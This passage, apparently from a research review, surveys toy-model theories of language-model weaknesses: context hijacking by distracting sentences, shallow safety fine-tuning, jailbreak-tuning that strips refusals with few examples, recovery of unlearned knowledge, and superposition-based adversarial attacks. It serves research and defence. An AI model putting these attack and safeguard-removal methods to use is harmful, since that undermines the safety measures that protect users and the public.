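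Suppose there are three concepts, with 000 standing for Paris and 111 for Chicago. A prompt containing 001, 010 and 100 gives Paris a score of 3/3, and no other candidate scores above 2/3. An attacker adds 110 twice, and 101 and 011 once each. Chicago now scores 4/7 and Paris 3/7, so the model answers "Chicago", although all the evidence for Paris is still in the prompt.

Trained models behaved much like this construction. Replacing their value matrices with the hand-built one reduced accuracy only slightly, and they became more likely to choose a false answer as more tokens drawn for it were mixed into the context. The construction also ignores word order and doesn't treat "not" specially, so denying that the tower is in Chicago can make the answer "Chicago" more likely, by as much as asserting it would.

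However, the construction does not explain why naming Chicago should help. A token raises the scores of its neighbours but not its own, so adding 111 (Chicago) to the prompt raises the scores of 110, 101 and 011 but not Chicago's. In the task, a token's presence in the prompt is even evidence that it is not the answer, because only the random tokens can include the answer. The theory fits the test with France and "French" better than the Eiffel Tower example that introduced the problem. Jiang and colleagues say that it explains context hijacking only partially.

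### Memory against examples in the prompt

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from linear self-attention, with one step of gradient descent per layer. The model has to label inputs +1 or −1 according to a hidden rule, which varies between prompts around a fixed average. The model's starting guess points in the direction of that average and represents what the model remembers from training.

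The attacker fills the prompt with N copies of one example. This example is nearly identical to the query but lies just across the boundary between the two labels, so its correct label is the opposite one. For a real language model, the counterpart would be "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about the capital of China. The sentence about Chicago fits less well because it doesn't give Chicago as the answer to anything.

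Li and colleagues show that the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in each training prompt and L is the number of layers. They then bound the error rate under attack by

c₁ − c₂ · (1 − kNd/(nL))ᴸ

Here d is the number of entries in each input, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and k covers constant and logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. Each layer moves the model's answer for the repeated example part of the way towards the attacker's label. The term with exponent L is the fraction of the original gap between the answer and that label that remains after the last layer.

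More layers help because many small steps close less of the gap than one large step. If kNd/n = 0.5, the fraction of the gap that remains is 0.50 with one layer and 0.56 with two. But the benefit soon levels off, with the fraction reaching 0.600 with 12 layers and 0.605 with 48.

### The depth prediction on GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers on questions about languages, countries, sports and cities. The deeper models generally took more repetitions of a misleading sentence before they gave a wrong answer. In one example, the 12-layer model named basketball as Rafael Nadal's best sport after two repetitions of a sentence about him being bad at basketball. The 24-layer model did so after eight repetitions and the 36-layer model after eleven.

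The theorem predicts the right direction but cannot explain an effect of this size. If its assumptions hold and k is the same at every depth, going from 12 to 48 layers allows only a few per cent more distractors for the same error. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. The researchers left out questions on which a model never gave the wrong answer, so each model's average may come from a different set of questions.

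Li and colleagues had noticed the pattern in GPT-2 before they built the theory, so the theory explains it only after the fact. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that longer training prompts make a model more robust. They confirmed this for linear transformers trained on the toy task, but did not test it on language models. Their training prompts had 10 to 40 examples with d = 20, while the theorem requires the number of examples, n, to be at least on the order of d², or 400. Under attack, the linear models' accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, whereas it would have fallen towards zero if they had adopted the attacker's label.

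### Why depth did not help in regression

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra layers in their regression experiments, but Li and colleagues found that deeper models were more robust on their classification task. Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, because Li and colleagues got the same result when they trained GPT-2-style models on that task.

A more likely reason is that Anwar and colleagues, in their regression attacks, searched for the most damaging example for each model, whereas Li and colleagues used the same kind of distractor throughout. In the linear theory, a distractor's effect grows with the square of its length, so an attacker who can lengthen it can easily cancel the small advantage of depth.

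The models also differ in how accurate their default predictions are. In the classification task, the starting guess is usually right, so a model that takes small steps stays close to a good answer. In the regression task, the hidden rules average to zero, so a model that hardly responds to its examples predicts roughly zero and is usually wrong. Finally, the regression attacker alters a few examples among many correct ones, while the classification attacker supplies the whole prompt. Running an optimised attack on the classification models would show how much the first difference matters.

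### Mentioned words become more likely

The two theories make the following predictions for language models:

| Change | Latent concept association | Linear classification |
|---|---|---|
| More distractors | The false answer wins once its votes exceed those for the true one | Errors increase, but more slowly after training on longer prompts |
| More layers | No prediction | Slightly more robust, with diminishing returns |
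| Larger model | No prediction | More robust only if it is deeper |
| One unrelated word | That word gains no votes | No effect on average |

The last prediction fails in both cases. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a single random word. They call this contextual entrainment and observed it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The probability of a distracting token often rose 10- to 100-fold.

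Entrainment alone is often too weak to change the answer. On questions about capital cities, a distracting sentence raised the wrong city's average rank among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th, but the correct city stayed first.

Other tests found more damage. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put one true statement about a different subject before each question, much as in the classification theory. For example, "Paris is part of France" preceded a question about which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell from 79% to 45% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79% to 73% for the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B did not get worse. Both versions of each model have the same number of layers, so training matters in a way that neither theory represents.

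### Model size

The effect of model size depends on the content of the distracting text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the context raised a distractor's logit, its score before softmax, in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters.

| Context before the question | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to the same question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
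| True statement on a related topic | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

In the Pythia family, larger models also resist relevant distractors better but are more susceptible to random words. The classification theory would suggest the first result if the larger models are also deeper. Kukreja and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing tendencies that strengthen with size, copying from the prompt and rejecting content that conflicts with what the model knows. The classification theory includes competition between memory and context, but no separate tendency to copy words regardless of their meaning.

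*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a more general link between size and robustness, also from linear self-attention. Its bound on the largest task shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of the model's capacity. Tests on 21 pretrained models supported the trend qualitatively, with diminishing returns in very deep ones. The random-word results suggest that this rule will not hold for every kind of distractor.

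### Attention heads and associative memory

Niu and colleagues also found that switching off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B moved the wrong capital's average rank from 38th back to about 1,290th, with little effect on most other tasks. The heads responsible differed between kinds of facts. Zheng and Shi (2026) later showed in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* that many of the heads are shared. Across 19 kinds of relations, switching off one common set of 80 heads reduced the distractors' influence about as much as switching off sets chosen for each relation. Sets chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones.

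These experiments show that attention heads help cause the problem. They do not show that the value matrix stores associations in the way Jiang and colleagues propose, because switching off a head removes the effects of both its attention pattern and its value matrix. A closer test would alter only the value matrix, as Jiang and colleagues did in their toy models.

In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied associative memory using short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The researchers measured surprisal, which is higher for words to which a model assigns a lower probability. In all ten models, "apple" had lower surprisal when the story had mentioned an apple earlier, even though it said Megan did not eat it. Human readers make a similar mistake. The result supports the idea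 that a denied word can still act as a cue, though contextual entrainment would also predict it.

They also studied attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. They chose the 25 heads in a Dutch GPT-2 model whose entropy differed most between stories that mentioned the apple only in the denial and stories that never mentioned it. Switching these heads off changed the surprisal of "apple" only in stories that had mentioned an apple. The same heads therefore seem to handle both real and mistaken connections.

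A measure called energy, borrowed from theories of associative memory, gave less support. Energy should be low when the current word closely matches an earlier one. But it was highest in the stories with the most matches, where Megan really had eaten an apple before. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that several matching words raised it, but in their formula another match lowers energy if nothing else changes. This result does not refute the theory of Jiang and colleagues, because that theory places the memory in the value matrix, while the formula measures how attention matches words.

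Latent concept association fits the measurements better on the influence of related words, while linear classification fits them better on the greater resistance of larger models to relevant distractors. Neither theory predicts the basic effect, entrainment. To guess which true sentence will mislead a model, a developer would do better to assume that any word in the prompt becomes more likely in the answer, especially if it is relevant to the question.

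## Safety fine-tuning studied on artificial grammars

The theories so far describe how a prompt affects a finished model. Two overlapping groups of researchers have studied an earlier step, the fine-tuning that developers use to make a model safe. They simplify mainly the data, training small but otherwise ordinary transformers on strings from an artificial grammar so that they know exactly what each model has learned. They then fine-tune the models to stop doing part of what they learned.

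### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace symbols with others, each with a fixed probability, until only letters remain (here a, b and c). Each prompt contained a 250-letter string from the grammar, preceded by tokens that named a task and a letter. In the main task, the model had to count how often the letter occurred in the last 40 positions. The model had about three million parameters and learned four other tasks, such as finding a letter's sixth occurrence.

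In pre-training, most counting prompts asked the model to count a's, while 0.1%, 10% or 30% asked it to count b's, depending on the version. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small change like this on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

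Fine-tuned models often failed when asked to count a's, especially if b had been rare in pre-training. But linear probes could usually still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. In models trained with small enough steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and impaired the new ability to count b's. The researchers chose these neurons by estimating which ones hurt performance on a. This method requires knowing the old task, but the result shows that a small part of the network was responsible for the failure.

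They also retrained the models to count a's. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pre-training and about 3,000 if it had been rare. A model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps, so relearning was 1.5 to 45 times as fast as learning for the first time. Fine-tuning the model directly to give wrong answers about a did not make the ability much harder to recover.

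Another experiment imitated a jailbreak. In pre-training, three tokens could stand for the counting task. One appeared with all three letters and the other two only with a. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's when given the first token. Afterwards it could not count a's when the prompt used that token, but it did so perfectly with either of the others, provided b had been common enough in pre-training. According to Jain and colleagues, if b was rare, all three tokens had appeared almost exclusively with a, so the model had learned to treat them alike and the fine-tuning affected all of them.

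Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on 91-million-parameter language models that write children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop writing plot twists. The most effective method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model pre-trained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up (81% against 75%), although it still predicted the text of such stories less accurately.

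Fine-tuning can destroy an ability if the training steps are large enough. Jain and colleagues compiled a transformer's parameters from a counting program, then fine-tuned the model with very large steps. It did not recover its original ability when they retrained it. Their claim covers only the fine-tuning that developers normally use, with steps 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pre-training.

### What the counting models predict

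These results imply that fine-tuning a real model hides an ability more than it removes it, so light retraining or unusual inputs should bring the ability back. They can't be used to predict how much retraining is enough, since even in the toy model the advantage over learning from scratch ranged from 1.5-fold to 45-fold. They also don't identify which unusual inputs would work, beyond suggesting that these should be ones the model learned to treat differently in pre-training.

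Part of the prediction was already known to be true when the paper appeared in November 2023. The paper cites two studies from the previous month in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of large language models. It also cites jailbreaks as a reason to suspect that unwanted abilities survive safety training. Around the same time, two other groups used different methods and reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning.

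The comparison with a model that never had the ability was more original, and it could have turned out differently. It implies that a model should relearn knowledge a developer tried to remove after pre-training faster than a model that never had that knowledge would learn it. Most of the evidence on this from large models came later.

### Clusters of safe and unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made the toy more like a chatbot that refuses requests. They observed that a task and its object are usually each safe alone but can be unsafe together. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. In the toy, each input has two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens from a grammar. Each task token is an instruction to replace every text token with another according to a fixed table.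 The combination of tasks and text determines whether an input counts as unsafe. Safety training teaches the model to respond to unsafe inputs with only a "null" token, which stands for a refusal.

The researchers compared three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the preferred output, direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it favour that output over a rejected one, and unlearning also penalises the rejected output. They modelled their attacks on a published classification of real jailbreaks. One attack combined a safe task with an unsafe one, and another mixed safe and unsafe text. A third used task tokens that were missing from the safety training but meant the same as familiar ones, much like a request in a rare language. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy in carrying out the instructions, for the larger of two training step sizes.

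| Safety training | Unsafe input, no attack | Safe and unsafe tasks | Safe and unsafe text | Unfamiliar task tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Supervised | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |

The first column is puzzling, because all three models also produced the null token on unsafe inputs with at least 99.6% accuracy. The supervised model's two figures add up to more than 150%, so they cannot describe the same outputs. The test may have supplied the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. If it did, the model had already seen part of a forbidden answer, and the table overstates how well the attacks would work on a model that has to start the answer itself.

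The last column would be a poor guide to real success rates in any case. The toy model carries out unfamiliar task tokens just as well as familiar ones, so an attack that avoids a refusal gets a correct answer. But real models are often worse in rare languages. The translation attack described in the first section, for example, usually avoided a refusal but rarely produced a useful answer.

The more important results are about how safety training works. For each layer, Jain and colleagues averaged the model's activations over safe inputs and over unsafe ones, then measured which average each new input's activations were closer to. Safety training separated safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, mainly in the deeper layers, and stronger training moved the clusters further apart.

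In the artificial-grammar experiments, safety fine-tuning worked by slightly changing the feed-forward layers. If W is a layer's original weight matrix and ΔW is the change from safety training, the layer now computes Wx + ΔWx for an input x. For safe inputs, ΔWx was close to zero, so the layer worked almost as before. For unsafe inputs, ΔWx was larger and pointed in directions where W produces little output, which gave later layers a signal they could use to refuse. Successful attacks produced little of this signal. Their activations resembled those of safe inputs, and the resemblance was closer for stronger attacks.

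Some resemblance was inevitable because the researchers analysed only successful attacks. A model that carries out an unsafe instruction is doing what it does for a safe one, so its activations are likely to be similar, at least near the output. The researchers got better evidence by scaling ΔW up. This made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs, as we would expect if ΔW causes the refusals. The models trained with DPO or unlearning did not benefit in the same way.

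Jain and colleagues checked some of these findings on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using short prompts that paired a verb with an object. The chat versions separated safe and unsafe prompts into different clusters. In Llama-2, the weight changes also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights hardly use. But the chat versions had general instruction training as well as safety training, so comparing them with the base models does not isolate the effect of safety training.

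The researchers measured attacked inputs only in the toy model, so they did not test their claim about jailbreaks on Llama. The findings in earlier sections on internal activations under many-shot and role-play attacks give the claim some support, but neither study tested whether the attack avoids a specific weight change like ΔW.

### Retraining real models

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most effective fine-tuning made a model especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. The resulting models gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores. In tests that included smaller open models, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful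 examples removed almost all refusals.

Ten examples cannot teach a model all the subjects it then answers questions about, so most of the knowledge must have survived safety training. The toy model predicts this, but few people would have been surprised, because training a model to refuse is not meant to erase what it knows, and successful jailbreaks had already shown that the knowledge was there.

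Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to work better in fine-tuning, though they had few data points. The wrapper account could explain this, since both attacks may bypass the same small change. Jain and colleagues studied both kinds of attack in 2023 but did not predict that their success rates would be related.

Unlearning is a harder test, because its purpose is to remove knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) evaluated several common methods on knowledge from pre-training. When a method left other abilities largely intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on supposedly forgotten biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after one unlearning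 method and 30 after a variant of it. Some other methods appeared to resist retraining only because they had ruined the model's general behaviour. The compiled counting model permanently lost its ability only under similarly aggressive training.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) rules out the possibility that the retraining data simply taught the answers again, which would make these recoveries less informative. It retrains on harmless data that does not contain the forgotten content, and the content still tends to return. Similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic, which the counting experiments did not suggest. A later toy study, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), helps explain why unrelated data can have this effect. After researchers erased one logical clause from a small network, training on other clauses moved the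 weights almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken, which random drift would not have done.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which related text can raise the probability of suppressed answers without containing them. The account does not cover unlearning methods that alter a model's internal representations, which include the two methods that TRIAGE found easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining easily reverses changes in the dominant directions of the representations, while changes in minor directions are more resistant. A method built on this finding substantially reduced recovery. So how shallow unlearning is depends partly on the method. The 2023 experiments could not have shown this because they tested only a few kinds of fine-tuning.

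Evidence on unusual inputs is mixed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), several lighter interventions, such as storing the parameters at lower precision, recovered nothing, and only retraining worked. These results don't show that the toy model failed, because the other task tokens worked only under certain conditions, but they give it little support because its prediction allows for both outcomes.

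### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

Unlike the original toy study, most of these experiments don't include a comparison model that never learned the material. Without one, it is hard to tell whether knowledge returned quickly because it was still in the model or because any competent model would have learned it quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The paper opens with a quotation about wrappers from the abstract of Jain and colleagues (2023), so in this case the toy study seems to have influenced what researchers tried on larger models.

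O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and pretrained models from scratch, without harming the models' other abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Other researchers had consistently needed only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pre-training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly weakened one such safeguard, Circuit Breakers, but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This is the strongest support for the 2023 prediction, because this larger experiment came later and tested the comparison directly.

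Filtering protects against less than the comparison might suggest. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models resist harmful fine-tuning better. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. The story-writing experiment fits this distinction, since plot twists are more like a style than a fact, and the control model learned to write them within 3,000 steps.

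Newer results complicate the contrast between hidden and missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters on data with medical documents filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.15 million if they also applied unlearning after pre-training, but 2.09 million if they had regularly trained it to predict medical text badly during pre-training.

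The figure for filtering alone looks far worse than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the measures differ. A model may learn to predict medical prose fairly well from its style and vocabulary long before it can answer factual questions. The small benefit of unlearning after pre-training fits the wrapper account, but that account does not explain why suppression during pre-training was 20 times as effective as filtering alone. In the counting experiments, the most resistant model that Jain and colleagues considered was one that had never learned to count a's. They did not test whether earlier training could make an ability even harder to learn. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used to pre-train the largest model, so the extra training would be a very small burden for an attacker who can obtain suitable text.

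## Modular addition and features in superposition

In the grammar experiments, researchers knew exactly what their models had learned but only partly how the models computed it. For modular addition, they have also worked out most of the computation, so it is a good test of whether understanding how a network works reveals how to attack it. The second toy model, superposition, leads to attacks more directly.

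### Addition on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 gives 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The model memorised these pairs quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

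The model's embeddings place each number at an angle on a circle. Modulo 7, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network holds only the sines and cosines of these angles, so it combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

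sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 5 and 4, the cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These results are the cosine and sine of 102.9°.

Each candidate answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here the correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. To widen the gap, the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. Adding a second circle that turns twice as fast raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0.40.

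Nanda and colleagues' model relied on five such speeds, or frequencies. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The researchers could therefore predict which internal damage would disable the model.

### Different circuits, same answers

Other training settings can produce a different algorithm. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this algorithm the pizza and the original one the clock, and found that one network can contain both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount these findings in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

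For 5 and 4, the average lies at 231.4°, half the total angle, and the network then has to double that angle. The closer together the two numbers are on the circle, the farther their average is from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, which have the same sum modulo 7. We therefore expect a small disturbance to change a pizza network's answer more easily when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, unless its other circles compensate. A clock network does not have this weakness, so two models with identical answers could have different weak points, as the regression transformers trained from different seeds did.

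McCracken and colleagues argue that both circuits carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so each group of neurons instead narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on one of the circles. The sets for different circles overlap at the right answer.

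The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of its own score. The researchers found the predicted structure in networks with one to four layers. But the description covers both circuits because it leaves out how each one combines the two numbers, which an attacker would need to know to disturb that step.

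Multiplication modulo 113 looked much less orderly until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reordered the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. The same is true modulo 7, where 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Their exponents add up to 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps, and 3³ is 6, the correct product.

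When the numbers were sorted by exponent, four frequencies stood out in Nguyen's model, and 97% of the neurons in its feed-forward layer responded mainly to a single frequency. About 80% of training runs with different seeds produced this mechanism. Earlier researchers had analysed such models with the numbers in their usual order and concluded that the models used all frequencies. A simple mechanism can therefore look like noise, even in a tiny network, if researchers don't know how to arrange the data.

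### No unusual prompts to find

The addition model accepts only 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. A computer can check them all, so no unusual input has to go untested. Developers can't test every prompt a language model accepts, and jailbreaks depend on that.

An attacker could still alter the model's embeddings or weights, and the circuit shows which change to make. To make the modulo-7 model answer 3 instead of 2, the attacker rotates the embedding of 5 by one step on every circle. But this turns it into the embedding of 6, so the model is correctly answering a different question. Anyone with that much access to a language model could also retrain it to stop refusing, without knowing anything about its circuits.

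No attack on a language model appears to have come from this work. The closest study, *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), trains a transformer on the same task, but its aim is to explain why models start to generalise so late in training.

Longer sums would make a more useful toy model. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add several numbers and found the same wave patterns in their attention weights. Adding four numbers modulo 31 allows 923,521 prompts, few enough to check them all, but adding five numbers modulo 113 allows about 18 billion. With that many prompts, a model could have rare failures that testing misses, and researchers could see whether its circuit helps them find those failures.

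### Addition in language models

The toy model has not led to attacks, but researchers have found its wave patterns in language models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on ordinary addition with numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.7% of sums right. Its feed-forward layers mainly used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer. Its attention layers mainly used fast waves, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, to work out properties such as the last digit. For 15 + 93, the slow waves favour numbers near 108, and the fast ones single out 108 among them.

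Removing the slow waves from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because each change produced the kind of error the researchers expected.

The toy model would have been misleading about where these waves come from. Small transformers develop them when trained only on modular addition, but GPT-2-XL did not develop them when trained from scratch on ordinary addition alone. The pre-trained GPT-2-XL had acquired them during its pre-training on text.

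Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as several angles and a position along a line, a shape they call a generalised helix. In GPT-J, replacing the internal representation of a number with a fitted helix preserved most of its influence on the answer. They conclude that all three models add with a form of the clock algorithm. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the helices of the two numbers being added, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two.

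Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models combine many separate rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. About 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B matched a rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

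The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule of thumb, and its activation is also a wave with a period of 2. They differ on whether such parts form a single algorithm.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing found that Claude 3.5 Haiku divides addition much as GPT-2-XL does, with one path estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit. The method traces circuits through a simplified copy of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that this copy matches the original partly because it includes correction terms for whatever the researchers have not explained.

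### Which sums fail

None of these accounts predicts which sums a model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues came closest to testing this, by comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it did not. On average, slightly more neurons had rules that applied to the failed problems, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules applied to them. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the failed problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark observed that all three of their models struggled more with larger numbers, but did not derive this from the helix.

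The wave account better predicts the kind of error a model makes. If a model gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong, its answer should be off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this in 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of Phi-2's, 87% of PaLM-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. But a person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of mistake, so the errors are weak evidence of waves in models whose insides the researchers could not inspect. An attacker also can't use them to choose a sum that will fail.

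### Features that share dimensions

Many researchers think of a network's internal state as a sum of features, such as "this text is in French", each with its own direction. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Changing one feature then alters the readouts of others, an effect called interference. Interference usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that rarely occurs naturally.

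If three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, the readout of each is its own value minus half of each of the others, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. An attacker who lowers two of the features by 0.5 each adds 0.25 twice to the readout of the third, raising it by 0.5. If the network acts whenever that readout passes a threshold, the attacker can trigger the action without changing the feature that is supposed to control it.

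But interference does not always create a weakness. If the network only has to identify the largest of these three features, no such attack can work. Each readout equals 1.5 times its feature minus half the total of all three, so the readouts are always in the same order as the features.

Four features in the same plane are vulnerable to attack. Suppose they point east, north, west and south, so each feature's readout is its value minus the value of the opposite feature. If their values are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the readout is 0.8 for east and 0.6 for north, and the network correctly outputs east as the largest feature. The attacker then lowers east and south by 0.06 and raises north and west by 0.06. East is still larger than north, at 0.94 against 0.86, but its readout is now 0.68 and north's is 0.72, so the network outputs north. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker could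 change the output to north only by making north larger than east, and then north would be the correct answer.

### Predicting the attack direction

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack of this kind for a linear network. If E is the matrix that turns inputs into the internal state, and w_s and w_t are the readout directions of the correct class and the attacker's target, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

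Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the four-feature example, this gives equal changes to all four inputs, with the signs used above.

They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence and attacked them with a gradient search. The attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula for the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A gradient search should therefore find roughly that direction whether or not the features overlap.

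In the paper's other tests of superposition, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned features at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the researchers kept just one class at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. They also varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. With independent inputs, the features were arranged differently in different training runs, and only 5% of attacks transferred between models. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% transferred. This suggests why attacks sometimes transfer between models that share no weights, provided their training data have a similar structure.

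### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which classify images, and inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step. An attack that turns a truck into a car should also shift the scores of unrelated classes, such as ship and horse, in a pattern set by the overlaps between class directions. The researchers compared this predicted pattern with the measured one, leaving out the correct class and the target because the attack changes those by design. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, they obtained these averages:

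| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The theory correctly predicts that the correlation weakens as the layer widens. But it describes attacks best on the least accurate models. When the layer has only two dimensions, an attack can hardly raise one class score without moving the others in a fixed pattern.

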